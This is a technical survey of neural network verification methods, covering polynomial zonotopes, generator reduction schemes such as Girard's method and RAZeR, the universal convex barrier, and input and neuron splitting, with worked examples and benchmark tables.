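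$$c + \sum_i \Big(\prod_k \alpha_k^{E_{ki}}\Big) g_i + \sum_j \beta_j\, g'_j, \qquad \alpha_k, \beta_j \in [-1,1],$$

where the exponents $E_{ki}$ are whole numbers. Each $\alpha_k$ has an identifier, which plays the same role as the labels in affine arithmetic. If two sets contain the same identifier, the verifier can recognise the shared variable. The $\beta_j$ have no identifiers and behave like ordinary independent errors.

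The advantage is clearest when a network multiplies uncertain quantities. Squaring $\alpha_1$ gives $\alpha_1^2$, with the exact range $[0,1]$, whereas the product rule of affine arithmetic introduces a new symbol and gives $[-1,1]$. In an example from Ladner and colleagues, a set has the coordinates $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_1^3 + 0.1\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_1^2$. The product of the first and third is exactly $\alpha_1^3$, and the square of the second is exactly

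$$\alpha_1^6 + 0.2\,\alpha_1^3\alpha_2 + 0.01\,\alpha_2^2.$$

Such products arise in graph neural networks, which process data attached to a graph's nodes and pass information along its edges. If both the data and the edges are uncertain, the network multiplies one uncertain matrix by another, and the same uncertain edges appear again in later layers. *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2026) applies a matrix version of these sets to networks built from analog circuits, whose properties vary with the manufacturing process.

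For an activation function, the verifier bounds each neuron's input, chooses a polynomial that approximates the function on this interval, evaluates it on the set and adds a generator for the approximation error. A straight line gives the same kind of enclosure as an ordinary zonotope. A higher-order polynomial can be tighter, but it makes the set's range harder to find. For $\alpha - \alpha^2$ with $\alpha \in [-1,1]$, the true range is $[-2, 0.25]$, but bounding the two terms separately gives $[-1,1] - [0,1] = [-2,1]$. The dependency problem reappears when the verifier bounds the range this way, even though the polynomial is exact.

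Researchers describe the link between polynomial zonotopes and the input differently. Wang and colleagues do not count polynomial zonotopes as approximations of a function, because their variables are not the system's initial state variables. Ladner and colleagues use identifiers to follow dependencies from one set to another. In practice, keeping this link depends on whether a program preserves the identifiers. The usual formula for adding two polynomial zonotopes places their variables in separate rows of the exponent matrix, so a program that applies it to two dependent sets loses the correlation between them.

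The tool comparison by Wang and colleagues also includes CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes. CORA reached a conclusion for 25 of the 28 pairs they ran it on, far more than the combination with α,β-CROWN, although they reported soundness problems on two of the benchmarks. So a method they classify as computing only ranges can still perform well on control systems.

### Tracing output constraints back to the input

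If the output still contains the input's noise symbols, a verifier can also use them in the opposite direction. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, use this to discard inputs that they have already proved safe. Take the single neuron $h_1 = 0.25 + 0.5\varepsilon_1 + 0.25\varepsilon_2$ with $x = \varepsilon_1$, and suppose that outputs of at least 0.9 are unsafe. Even if $\varepsilon_2$ is 1, an unsafe output requires

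$$0.25 + 0.5\varepsilon_1 + 0.25 \ge 0.9, \quad\text{so}\quad \varepsilon_1 \ge 0.8.$$

The verifier can therefore shrink the input range from $[-1,1]$ to $[0.8,1]$. On the smaller range the neuron is stable, so a second pass gives $h_1 = x$ and leaves exactly the unsafe inputs, $[0.9,1]$. If no inputs remain after such a pass, the network is safe.

For a general zonotope, let the unsafe outputs satisfy $Ay \le b$. Write the output as $y = c + G\beta + H\gamma$, where $\beta$ contains the input's noise symbols and $\gamma$ those from approximation errors. All unsafe inputs then satisfy

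$$AG\,\beta \le b - Ac + |AH|\,\mathbf 1.$$

If the verifier renames the symbols at a cut, the output no longer contains $\beta$, and this inequality cannot exclude any inputs. The same happens if $\beta$ cancels. For the sum $h_1 + h_2$, only inputs with $|x| \ge 0.9$ produce a value of at least 0.9, but the zonotope's expression for the sum does not contain $\varepsilon_1$, so the method cannot exclude inputs with $|x| < 0.9$ until it splits the input range.

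Koller and colleagues combined the method with branch and bound, which splits a problem into smaller ones until the verifier can solve each of them. They compared versions with and without the backward step on the ACAS Xu networks and on safenlp, a set of networks that classify sentences. The averages cover only problems that both versions solved.

| | ACAS Xu without | ACAS Xu with | safenlp without | safenlp with |
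|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of subproblems | 1,611 | 652 | 4,402 | 1,529 |
| Problems solved | 99.5% | 99.5% | 80.8% | 89.2% |
| Longest solution time | 32.5 s | 15.1 s | 19.9 s | 12.4 s |
| Longest time per iteration | 119 ms | 303 ms | 54 ms | 89 ms |

The backward step made each iteration slower, but it reduced the number of subproblems enough to make the search faster overall on both ACAS Xu and safenlp. It increased the number of problems solved only on safenlp. α,β-CROWN still did better than the complete program, having solved every problem in both sets in a 2024 competition, although on a more powerful graphics card.

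The shared symbols also help find counterexamples. The verifier chooses values for the noise symbols that push the output furthest into the unsafe set, finds the corresponding input and runs the real network on it. Within 50 iterations on safenlp, this method found counterexamples for 647 problems, compared with 257 for a standard attack that follows the network's gradient.

### The price in modularity

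A symbolic interface makes the proofs of the two parts depend on each other. With an ordinary interface set, the second proof does not need to mention the input at all. With a relation $R$ between input and hidden layer, the first proof has to show that

$$(x, f_{1:k}(x)) \in R \quad\text{for every } x \in X,$$

and the second proof covers the pairs in $R$. If someone retrains the first part or changes the input region, the second proof remains valid only if the new pairs also lie in $R$.

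Checking containment is much harder here than with a box. For an MNIST network with 200 neurons at the cut, $R$ is a set in 984 dimensions, and testing whether one general zonotope contains another is infeasible at that size. The relation also may not apply to other inputs. When Fischer and colleagues verified 729 patch positions, different pixels varied at each position, so a relation for one patch would not generally cover another. Their template boxes can cover many patches because they refer only to the hidden layer.

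Symbolic interfaces also make it harder to update a proof after retraining. Cheng and Yan can check each retrained layer separately because each check starts from a stored set. With symbolic remainders, retraining the third layer changes every matrix product that includes its weights, so the verifier has to recompute the error terms in all later layers.

Renaming the symbols at the cut produces a zonotope that preserves the correlations among the hidden neurons but no longer refers to the input. A proof for this zonotope therefore applies to any input region whose hidden values lie inside it, though checking that they do is still difficult. If the network has no skip connections and the property concerns only the output, renaming is as tight as keeping the original symbols.

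The verifier can instead make the second part symbolic. It chooses a box $D$ of possible hidden values and computes linear bounds on the output in terms of the hidden neurons. These bounds depend only on the second part and on $D$, so the verifier can store them and combine them with any first part whose hidden values lie in $D$. When it substitutes the first part's expressions for the hidden neurons, correlated terms can still cancel.

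This reuse can loosen the result, because the stored bounds must hold on all of $D$. For the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1.2)$ and $D = [0,1]^2$, the stored upper bound is $0.4\,(h_1 + h_2)$. Combined with the zonotope for $h_1$ and $h_2$, it gives 0.4, half of the 0.8 that the box alone gives. A verifier that analyses the neuron directly from the zonotope obtains the exact value 0, but must repeat the analysis whenever the zonotope changes.

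## Limiting the number of generators and the wrapping this brings back

A symbolic interface takes memory because a zonotope has a generator for each uncertain input and another for each unstable neuron. A verifier that runs short of memory has to enclose some of these generators in a box, which brings back wrapping on a smaller scale. How fast the wrapping grows depends on which generators the verifier boxes and how often.

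### How many generators a network needs

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If a network for these images has twelve hidden layers of 4,096 neurons each, and half the neurons in every layer are unstable, the zonotope starts with 3,072 generators and gains 2,048 per layer, ending with 27,648. Each generator has 4,096 entries, so at four bytes per number they take up 453 MB, compared with 33 KB for a box. Applying another $4096 \times 4096$ matrix takes about $4.6 \cdot 10^{11}$ multiplications, nearly 14,000 times as many as for a box. A verifier that splits the problem and analyses 100 subproblems at once would need 45 GB.

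Fingerhut and colleagues give the running time of zonotope propagation as order $n^2 q L$ for $L$ layers with at most $n$ neurons each and $q$ generators. Since $q$ can grow in proportion to $nL$, the running time can grow in proportion to $n^3L^2$, the same rate they give for CROWN. Doubling the depth can therefore roughly quadruple the running time.

The order of a zonotope is its number of generators divided by its dimension. For the last hidden layer here, the order is 6.75. The order rises much faster in control loops. If a system has two state variables and its controller has 200 unstable neurons, each time step adds 100 to the order, so a long analysis has to remove generators regularly.

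The new generators from a ReLU layer need almost no storage at first, because each has a single nonzero entry. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) stores the errors they represent as a separate box, with one number per neuron. However, the next affine layer mixes the neurons and turns the box into a full set of generators.

### Three ways to remove generators

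A verifier can't simply delete a generator, because the smaller set might miss values that the network produces. It can merge parallel generators without enlarging the set, for example $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$ into $(3,3)$. Other reductions usually add points to the set.

Consider the zonotope with centre 0 and generators $(6,2)$, $(2,6)$, $(2,1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(1,1)$, and suppose that the verifier may keep only four, which is order 2. *Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes Girard's method, the standard choice, for a target order $\rho$ in $n$ dimensions:

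1. Keep the $(\rho-1)n$ longest generators, here $(6,2)$ and $(2,6)$.
2. Add up the absolute values of the others, entry by entry. This gives the half-widths of their interval hull, here $(4,4)$.
3. Replace them with one generator along each axis, here $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$.

The second method uses principal component analysis (PCA) to align the box with the main directions of the discarded generators. These directions are the eigenvectors of $G_S G_S^{\mathsf T}$, where the columns of $G_S$ are the discarded generators. In the example they are the two diagonals, and the new generators are $(4,4)$ and $(1,-1)$. The turned box has area 32, compared with 64 for the axis-parallel box and 20 for the set that both enclose. *Orthogonal Transformations* shows that these directions minimise a computable upper bound on the box's volume, although they do not always give the smallest box.

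Absorption, the third method, adds no box. The verifier chooses $n$ linearly independent generators as a basis, writes each surplus generator as a combination of them, and lengthens the basis generators enough to cover it. For example,

$$(1,1) = \tfrac18\,(6,2) + \tfrac18\,(2,6),$$

so the verifier can remove $(1,1)$ by making both long generators one eighth longer. This already leaves four. Absorbing the other two short generators as well makes the long ones half as long again and leaves only two.

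| Method | Generators | Area | Half-width of each neuron | Half-width of $x_1+x_2$ | Half-width of $x_1-x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 276 | 12 | 24 | 10 |
| Girard | 4 | 448 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| PCA | 4 | 352 | 13 | 24 | 10 |
| Absorbing $(1,1)$ | 4 | 282 | 12 | 24 | 11 |
| Absorbing all three | 2 | 288 | 12 | 24 | 12 |

Girard's method leaves each neuron's range unchanged, but it loosens the next layer's bounds if that layer computes $x_1 - x_2$, because the generator $(1,1)$ cancels in this difference and the box that replaces it does not. The PCA box keeps the difference exact but widens the range of each neuron, which can make a stable neuron unstable.

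Absorption does best in this example because the surplus generators point between the two long ones. It does badly when the basis generators are nearly parallel. With the basis $(6,5)$ and $(5,6)$, the short generator $(1,-1)$ is the first minus the second, and absorbing it doubles the length of both.

The choice of method sometimes makes no difference. For a model of a pendulum that can hit a wall, *Robust explicit model predictive control for hybrid linear systems with parameter uncertainties* (2023) reports the same volume error for Girard's method and the PCA variant, 0.673% on average and at most 1.995%. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019) searches for a better enclosure directly by minimising an upper bound on the Hausdorff distance between the original and the reduced zonotope. However, its examples are two-dimensional, and solving an optimisation problem at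 every layer of a wide network would take far longer than boxing.

### How repeated reduction compounds

Boxing the short generators is a wrapping step applied to a small part of the set. Suppose each step rotates a square of half-width 1 by 45° and adds a new error of up to 0.001 in each coordinate. With a limit of four generators, Girard's method keeps the two long generators of the square and boxes all the errors. The square itself never wraps, but the half-width of the error box follows

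$$e_k = \sqrt2\, e_{k-1} + 0.001.$$

After 17 steps it is 0.87, compared with 0.02 if the verifier keeps every generator. One step later, the error box is larger than the square. Kühn's schedule, which rarely boxes large blocks, slows this growth.

*RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) reports measurements for systems of nonlinear differential equations. On the LALO-W05 benchmark, Girard's method gave a final width of 0.0605 with order 20 and 1.69 with order 3. The system and the initial set were the same, so at least 96% of the width at order 3 came from the tighter limit. On the BIO benchmark, lowering the order from 20 to 3 widened the result by only 9%.

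### Looking ahead to the next step

RAZeR chooses between boxing and absorption separately for each generator, depending on the matrix $M$ that the next step will apply. Let $g$ be a surplus generator, $G^*$ the matrix of basis generators and $v$ the coefficients with $g = G^*v$. With $\|\cdot\|_1$ for the sum of absolute values, the two costs are

$$\text{boxing: } \big\|\,|M|\,|g|\,\big\|_1 - \|Mg\|_1, \qquad \text{absorption: } \big\|\,|MG^*|\,|v|\,\big\|_1 - \|Mg\|_1.$$

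The program compares how much wider each option makes the interval hull after the next step. It absorbs $g$ if absorption widens the hull less, then boxes as many of the remaining generators as the limit requires.

For the matrix from the two-step example, the penalty is 2 for boxing $(1,1)$ and 1 for absorbing it into $(6,2)$ and $(2,6)$, so RAZeR absorbs it. Boxing $(1,-1)$ also has a penalty of 2, but absorbing it into $(6,5)$ and $(5,6)$ has a penalty of 22, so RAZeR boxes it.

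If the next matrix is unknown, the program can instead estimate the over-approximation from boxing a generator as a fixed fraction $\tau$ of the generator's size. Krsmanović and colleagues tested both versions with orders 3, 5, 10 and 20 on eleven scenarios, most of them from ARCH-COMP, a competition for verification tools. The table gives the final width, where smaller is better, for four scenarios. The older methods are Girard's, a variant by Combastel, PCA and absorption alone.

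| Scenario | Order | Girard | Best older method | RAZeR | RAZeR with $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LALO-W05 | 3 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| LALO-W05 | 20 | 0.0605 | 0.0605 | 0.0418 | 0.062 |
| ROES | 3 | 24.8 | 24.8 | 8.63 | 10.5 |
| ROES | 20 | 3.59 | 3.59 | 3.56 | 3.49 |
| JET | 3 | failed | 0.0276 | 0.159 | 0.0433 |
| JET | 20 | 0.0269 | 0.0252 | 0.0319 | 0.0283 |
| BIO | 3 | 0.0187 | 0.0187 | 0.0187 | 0.0186 |
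| BIO | 20 | 0.0171 | 0.0171 | 0.0171 | 0.0172 |

RAZeR completed all 44 runs, while Girard's method completed 43, PCA 18 and absorption alone 9, because the sets exploded in the remaining runs. Krsmanović and colleagues explain that repeated reductions can shear the basis until absorption enlarges the set too much, and that boxing then restores a better shape. By their count, RAZeR matched or beat the best older method in 82% of cases and took 10% more computing time on average.

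The size of the gain varies widely. In three of the eleven scenarios, RAZeR and Girard's method agree to within about 1% at every order. On the JET scenario with order 3, RAZeR is almost six times looser than absorption alone, and on ROBE it is more than seven times looser than Combastel's method. Krsmanović and colleagues attribute these failures to inaccurate predictions of the next matrix. The version with $\tau = 0.1$, which makes no prediction, is much tighter in both cases and on LALO-W05 with order 3.

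The RAZeR paper suggests using the method for neural networks but does not test it on any. One advantage of networks is that the verifier knows the next layer's weights exactly. But absorption requires solving a linear system with one unknown per neuron in the layer, which is slow for wide layers.

### How much of the divergence reduction explains

The water-tank experiment by Fingerhut and colleagues used Girard's method to limit zonotopes to order 20, which means 40 generators for two tanks. The zonotopes from eight-layer networks grew explosively even with a limit ten times higher.

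The full test covered orders 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 for the water tanks and a pendulum, with three trained networks per system and five initial sets per network. The enclosure shrank about tenfold between orders 20 and 200, mostly before order 100. Doubling the limit from 100 to 200 made little difference, which suggests that reduction was no longer adding much error at order 100.

Between steps 11 and 30 of the main experiment, the median size grew by an average factor of more than 40 per step. The tenfold gain from the higher order is smaller than one step of this growth, which would explain why it did not delay the explosion. If the growth was steady, the size after 20 steps was around $10^{21}$, and reduction accounts for about one of these 21 orders of magnitude.

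The rest comes mainly from the activation functions, and the individual runs suggest that the cause is the feedback between set size and approximation error. In the main experiment, every eight-layer run either stayed below a size of 10 or exceeded 1,000. We would expect this if a set either stays small enough for the system's contraction to outweigh the approximation error or grows without limit.

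The result applies only to these networks. Lowering the order had a much larger effect on LALO-W05. A user can run the same test on any problem by raising the generator limit until the output set stops shrinking. Any over-approximation that remains then has another cause.

### A network that needs no generators

The mixed-monotone networks of Fingerhut and colleagues subtract one monotone subnetwork from another. Two evaluations are enough to bound the output, so no generators are needed. With eight layers, bounding the output this way was 32 times as fast as propagating a zonotope.

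Fingerhut and colleagues also extend the lower limit on the width of this bound, the function's total rise and fall, to several inputs. They consider sequences of points in the input box along which no coordinate ever decreases, and let $\nu(x)$ be the largest total change of the function $\Phi$ along any such sequence from the lower corner to $x$. The division

$$\Phi_+ = \tfrac12(\nu + \Phi), \qquad \Phi_- = \tfrac12(\nu - \Phi)$$

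attains the limit. Both parts are monotone, because $\nu$ rises by at least as much as $\Phi$ changes. For $1 - |x-1|$ on $[0,2]$, $\nu(x) = x$, and the formula gives $\min(x,1)$ and $\max(x-1,0)$.

For the water tanks, the enclosure stayed close to the sampled set at every time step, even though the method passes a box from each step to the next. The tanks suit this method unusually well because a higher level now never leads to a lower level later, so opposite corners of a box bound all later states. For a system whose states rotate, passing on boxes would bring back the usual wrapping. Fingerhut and colleagues tested multiple time steps only on the tanks.

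They also report that with 100 uncertain inputs, the zonotope's output range was 360 times as wide as the sampled range, compared with 1.17 times for their own method. However, at least one of the ordinary networks in that test fitted the data poorly, and in their appendix they rule out using such cases to compare methods. With 20 inputs, where the fit was good, the ratios were 1.77 for the zonotope and 1.07 for their method.

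### Noise symbols in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, produce generators especially quickly. They represent a text as a sequence of tokens, each with a vector of numbers. In self-attention, the network multiplies vectors in pairs to obtain scores, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

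The network then uses these weights to average the tokens' vectors. Every product of two uncertain quantities needs an approximation.

An attention step on 32 tokens, with 128 numbers per token and four attention heads (copies of the mechanism that work in parallel), computes 4,096 scores, 4,096 softmax weights and 4,096 averaged values. If each adds one generator, the step adds 12,288, as many as six hidden layers of the CIFAR-10 network above. Transformers also have skip connections, and it makes sense to reduce the zonotope before a skip connection branches off, because both branches then contain the same new symbols, which can still cancel when the branches meet.

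Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, extended zonotopes to perturbations with a limit on their total size. They certified perturbations with an average radius 28 times that of earlier methods. Reducing the number of noise symbols can widen the bounds if it discards a joint limit on them. For example, if the squares of 100 symbols add up to at most 1, their sum ranges over $[-10,10]$. Replacing the sum of 50 of them with an independent interval widens this to about $[-14.1, 14.1]$, because the kept symbols and the new interval can reach their limits at the same time.

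More recent work has focused on the approximations. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) tightens the linear bounds for products of vectors. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) encloses softmax in polynomial zonotopes, using an equivalent formula based on logarithms that avoids division. Computing exponentials and then dividing fails for wide sets because the computed range of the denominator can include zero.

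Because all the softmax outputs share symbols, the verifier can bound the difference between two of them directly. Suppose the scores are $t + 0.5$, $t$ and $0$, with $t$ in $[-2,2]$. The first output is always larger than the second, by at least 0.06. But the first can be as low as 0.16 and the second as high as 0.36, so subtracting their ranges gives a lower bound of $-0.2$ on the difference. This loss arises because the first two outputs rise together. The paper attributes this kind of loss to outputs that move in opposite directions, but interval subtraction is exact for two such outputs if their ranges are exact. A reduction that boxes the symbol for $t$ would again leave the verifier unable to prove that the first output is larger.

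### Which dependencies to keep

The best time to reduce a zonotope in a ReLU network is immediately after a ReLU layer. The layer's new error generators are parallel to the axes, and so are the generators of the box that replaces the discarded ones. The verifier can merge these two groups of generators without further loss, so the box adds few generators or none. In the CIFAR-10 network, keeping 8,192 generators and replacing the rest with a box leaves at most 12,288 and cuts memory from 453 MB to 201 MB.

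If a later step uses the input again, the verifier should keep the input's symbols and first box the symbols that come from approximation errors. In *Learning from Uncertain Data*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained linear models on data with uncertain entries by running gradient descent on a zonotope of possible models. When they reduced the whole zonotope at every step, it could diverge even though a bounded zonotope contained all the optimal models. They instead kept every symbol that came from the data, whose number does not grow, and reduced only the symbols introduced by approximations. Together with a box in suitable coordinates, this guarantees a stable result for linear regression with a penalty on large weights.

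Absorption is risky when symbols must keep their meaning. Absorbing the second term of $y = \varepsilon_1 + 0.5\varepsilon_2$ gives $y = 1.5\,\hat\varepsilon$, where $\hat\varepsilon$ is a new symbol. If a program kept calling it $\varepsilon_1$, it would compute $y - 1.5\varepsilon_1$ as always 0, when its true range is $[-1,1]$. Boxing leaves the kept symbols unchanged. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) likewise recommends keeping the most significant symbols and replacing the others with new independent ones.

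For the remaining generators, length is a poor guide to importance. Let $a$ contain the response of the final quantity to each neuron, as in the estimate for choosing a cut. If the later layers are linear, boxing a generator $g$ increases the half-width of the final quantity by exactly

$$\sum_j |a_j|\,|g_j| \;-\; \Big|\sum_j a_j g_j\Big|.$$

The verifier should keep the generators for which this difference is largest. For the quantity $x_1 - x_2$, boxing the long generator $(10,0)$ does not loosen the bound, while boxing the short generator $(1,1)$ loosens it by 2. Girard's method would keep the first and box the second. RAZeR measures the error from boxing with an expression of the same form, using the next layer's matrix in place of $a$. When no further step follows, Krsmanović and colleagues suggest using the directions of the safety property instead.

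In the CIFAR-10 network, computing this score for all 27,648 generators takes about 230 million multiplications, a tiny fraction of what the next affine layer requires. The resulting ranking is only approximate when later neurons are unstable, because a generator that hardly affects the final quantity can still widen a neuron's input interval and increase the error at its ReLU.

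## What no convex interface set can recover

Boxes, polytopes and ordinary zonotopes are convex, but the reachable set of a hidden layer often isn't. When it isn't, every convex interface set contains points that the network never produces, however long the verifier searches for a tight one.

Take again the hidden layer with $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ for $x$ in $[-1,1]$, and let the rest of the network compute the smaller of the two values. One more hidden layer is enough for this, because

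$$\min(h_1, h_2) = h_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2).$$

At least one of the two neurons is always zero, so the output is always 0. But the hidden set contains $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so every convex interface set also contains their midpoint $(0.5, 0.5)$, which leads to the output 0.5. Analysing the later layers exactly doesn't help, since they map this point to 0.5. If the last layer multiplies its result by 1,000, the bound rises to 500, but the true output is still 0.

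Adding the input to the interface doesn't remove the point either. The triples $(x, h_1, h_2)$ include $(1,1,0)$ and $(-1,0,1)$, whose midpoint is $(0, 0.5, 0.5)$. The table gives the output range for several interfaces when the verifier analyses the later layers exactly.

| Interface | Range of $\min(h_1,h_2)$ |
|---|---|
| Box | $[0, 1]$ |
| Zonotope | $[-0.5, 0.5]$ |
| Convex hull of the hidden set | $[0, 0.5]$ |
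| Polynomials of order 2 (not convex) | $[-0.25, 0.25]$ |
| Two sets, for $x \le 0$ and $x \ge 0$ | $0$ |

The error appears only because the later layers are nonlinear. A linear function has the same maximum and minimum on a set as on its convex hull, so using the hull would not loosen the output bounds if only an affine layer followed. This is why exact bounds are possible in principle for networks with a single hidden layer. Mao and colleagues note in their paper on multi-neuron relaxations that earlier work had obtained such bounds for all of these networks by relaxing enough neurons jointly.

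### The universal convex barrier

A verifier might hope to avoid the loss by never cutting the network and solving for all layers at once. Mao and colleagues prove that this is not enough. In their setting, the verifier describes the values in the network by linear constraints, and a linear program finds the smallest and largest output that the constraints allow. They count an affine map and the ReLU step after it as two layers, and distinguish two kinds of relaxation:

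- In a layerwise relaxation, each constraint involves only two neighbouring layers. The tightest one takes, for every layer, the convex hull of all pairs of input and output, given the polytope of values that enters the layer.
- In a cross-layer relaxation with span $r$, a constraint can link the values before and after each of $r$ consecutive layers. The tightest one takes the convex hull of all the combinations of values that occur there together.

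The proof for layerwise relaxations divides the network at any hidden layer $k$:

1. The constraints on the earlier layers and those on the later layers have only the values $z_k$ in common.
2. The earlier constraints are convex and sound, so they allow every point in the convex hull of $f_{1:k}(X)$.
3. The later constraints have to be sound for every $z_k$ that the earlier ones allow, so they cannot exclude any of these points.
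4. Every point $z_k$ of the hull, together with its output $f_{k+1:L}(z_k)$, therefore satisfies the whole linear program.

The computed upper bound is thus at least the maximum of $f_{k+1:L}$ over the convex hull of $f_{1:k}(X)$. Even without a cut, a layerwise verifier's bound is no tighter than the one obtained by passing on the convex hull at any hidden layer and analysing the remaining layers exactly.

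Together with this result, the example above proves that the error has no upper limit. An affine map turns any input polytope with more than one point into the interval $[-1,1]$, and the network then computes $2T \min(h_1,h_2)$ for some large $T$. The true output is 0, but the upper bound is at least $T$. Mao and colleagues prove this with a different network, whose hidden neurons are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. They also show that the computed range can be arbitrarily many times as wide as a true range of nonzero width, so the error does not come only from scaling the output.

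A cross-layer relaxation that spans the whole example network gives the exact output, 0. To make relaxations with longer spans inexact too, Mao and colleagues insert identity layers, which pass their values on unchanged, between the two parts of the network. If the relaxation spans no more layers than were inserted, no constraint connects the two parts, and the hidden values again have to pass through a convex set. By the paper's count, the example has five layers. Seven identity layers are enough for a relaxation that spans half of all layers, because the network then has 12 layers and the span is 6. For a relaxation that spans 90%, 55 identity layers are enough.

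The theorem therefore has a sharp threshold at $\alpha = 1$, where $\alpha$ is the fixed fraction of layers that a relaxation spans (rounded down to a whole number of layers, with a minimum of one). At $\alpha = 1$ the relaxation is complete, meaning that it gives exact bounds for every network. For any $\alpha$ below 1, even 0.99, no bound on its error holds for every network. Researchers had called this limit a single-neuron barrier, but Mao and colleagues propose calling it a universal convex barrier. They also extend the result to other activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh.

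Setting $\alpha = 1$ is impractical because finding the convex hull of everything the network computes is at least as hard as verifying the network. Existing verifiers use much looser convex approximations. For example, GCP-CROWN adds linear constraints, known as cutting planes, to CROWN's bounds.

### What follows for a particular network

The theorem states that every such relaxation fails on some network, which may not be the network a user wants to verify. Mao and colleagues prove that the tightest layerwise relaxation is exact whenever the reachable set of every layer is a convex polytope. For example, a network can compute the larger of two numbers in $[0,1]$ as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The reachable set of its hidden layer is a triangle, so the tightest layerwise relaxation gives the exact upper bound of 1, while the ordinary triangle relaxation of the single unstable neuron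 gives 1.5.

A nonconvex hidden set doesn't always cause an error either. For example, the convex hull gives the exact range $[0,1]$ for the sum $h_1 + h_2$. An error arises only if the later layers reach a more extreme value at a spurious point than at any real one, and it prevents a proof only if that value violates the property. The hull is still good enough to prove that $\min(h_1,h_2)$ stays below 0.6. The padded networks in the proof are also easy to repair, since a program can delete identity layers before it starts the analysis.

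The barrier depends on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself. Mao and colleagues show this by adding layers that clip the output $y$ to its true range $[m,n]$:

$$m + \mathrm{ReLU}(y - m) - \mathrm{ReLU}(y - n).$$

The new network computes the same function on the input set, and a relaxation that treats the ReLUs jointly now gives exactly $[m,n]$. This construction can't be used for verification, because building the layers requires the exact bounds. But every continuous piecewise linear function therefore has at least one network that a layerwise relaxation bounds exactly. If the verifier relaxes each neuron separately, no such network exists even for the maximum of two inputs on the unit square.

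### Splitting the input

A union of convex sets need not be convex, so a verifier can avoid the barrier by using several sets. The simplest way is to split the input region, as Xiang and colleagues do. In the example, splitting at $x = 0$ leaves one segment of the hidden set in each half, and both halves give exactly 0.

Using more pieces doesn't always tighten the bound. With three equal pieces, the middle one is $[-1/3, 1/3]$, and the convex hull of its hidden set contains $(1/6, 1/6)$, so the bound is $1/6$. For an odd number $N$ of equal pieces, the bound is $1/(2N)$. The error therefore shrinks gradually when the splits are at arbitrary points, but a split where a neuron switches between on and off removes it.

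Because the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs, splitting suits only networks with few inputs, such as controllers. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) uses fewer pieces by splitting only where and when boxes grow quickly. Its program follows a box through a fraction of a control step and estimates the box's width at the end of the step. If the estimate exceeds a limit, the program goes back to the start of the step and divides the box. The new pieces can reuse the network bounds computed for the larger box, so they add little computing time. On one benchmark, the method produced sets 33% more accurate than those from the best earlier partitioning methods, in a quarter of the time.

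Splitting still helps after a cut only if the verifier passes on a separate interface set for each piece and analyses the second part once for each set. If it merges the two segments from the example into one convex set, that set again contains $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the bound returns to 0.5. But never merging can be impractical. If every control step splits each set in two, 20 steps produce more than a million sets. Merging loses no precision when the union of the pieces is convex, so a verifier should merge such pieces first.

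### Analysing only the boundary

For some networks, it is enough to split the boundary of the input region. Liang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis*, use networks that are homeomorphisms on the input region, which means that they are continuous and one-to-one and have a continuous inverse. Such a network maps the boundary of the input region onto the boundary of the reachable set. If the enclosure of this boundary lies in a safe set without holes or cavities, the interior of the reachable set lies there too. (Liang and colleagues ask only for a simply connected safe set. In three dimensions a hollow ball also meets that condition, so the requirement is too weak in general, but every convex safe set is suitable.)

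Their example has two inputs, five hidden tanh neurons and two outputs, and the input region is the unit square. Interval arithmetic was too loose to prove safety on the undivided square or on its undivided boundary. Dividing the whole square took $10^4$ equal pieces, whereas 400 pieces of the boundary were enough. These numbers correspond to 100 intervals per side. In general, a cube in $n$ dimensions with $k$ intervals per side has

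$$k^n \ \text{pieces in total and}\ 2n\,k^{n-1} \ \text{on its boundary},$$

so the saving is a factor of $k/(2n)$. This is 25 in the example and 10 for five inputs with the same $k$. The cost still grows exponentially, and with 50 or more inputs there would be no saving at all for $k = 100$.

The condition requires the network to have as many outputs as inputs, which rules out most classifiers. The network must also be one-to-one. Some designs, such as invertible residual networks, are one-to-one by construction. For other networks, Liang and colleagues compute the matrix of partial derivatives in interval arithmetic and check that its determinant cannot be zero. This test needs a differentiable network, so it doesn't apply to ReLU networks, which are often not one-to-one anyway because ReLU maps all negative values to zero.

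A network that fails the test on the whole region may still pass on parts of it. In a second example with seven hidden neurons, Liang and colleagues divided the input square into 40,000 pieces, and the network passed on 31,473 of them. Points inside this part of the square cannot map to the boundary of the reachable set, so the verifier can leave them out.

At a cut, the enclosures of the boundary generally don't contain the interior of the hidden reachable set, so they are not an interface set in the usual sense. Passing them to the second part is sound only if that part is also one-to-one. Merging them into one convex set fills in the interior and makes the interface valid for any second part, but it also brings back the spurious points.

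### Branching on unstable neurons

A verifier can split the problem by the sign of an unstable neuron's input instead of splitting the network's input at chosen values. In each branch the neuron is linear and needs no relaxation. Once no unstable neurons remain, the network is affine on the branch, and a linear program gives exact bounds. Branch and bound stops splitting a branch sooner if its convex bounds are already tight enough.

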